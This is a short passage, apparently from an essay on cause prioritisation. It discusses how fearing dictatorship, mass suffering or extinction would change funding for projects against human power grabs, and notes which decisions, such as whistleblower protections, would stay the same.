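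Funding to prevent human takeover might also go to different projects. Someone who fears a stagnant dictatorship mainly wants to stop any one group from gaining permanent power. Someone who fears mass suffering wants this too, and has an extra reason to keep sadistic people out of positions from which they could seize control.

Other decisions would probably stay the same. Whistleblower protections are worth having whether the main danger is extinction, dictatorship or suffering. The two s-risk organisations already know what they are trying to prevent. A voter like Buck, who thinks improving the future matters more but is much harder, would need to see a project that works before a new probability changed his mind.
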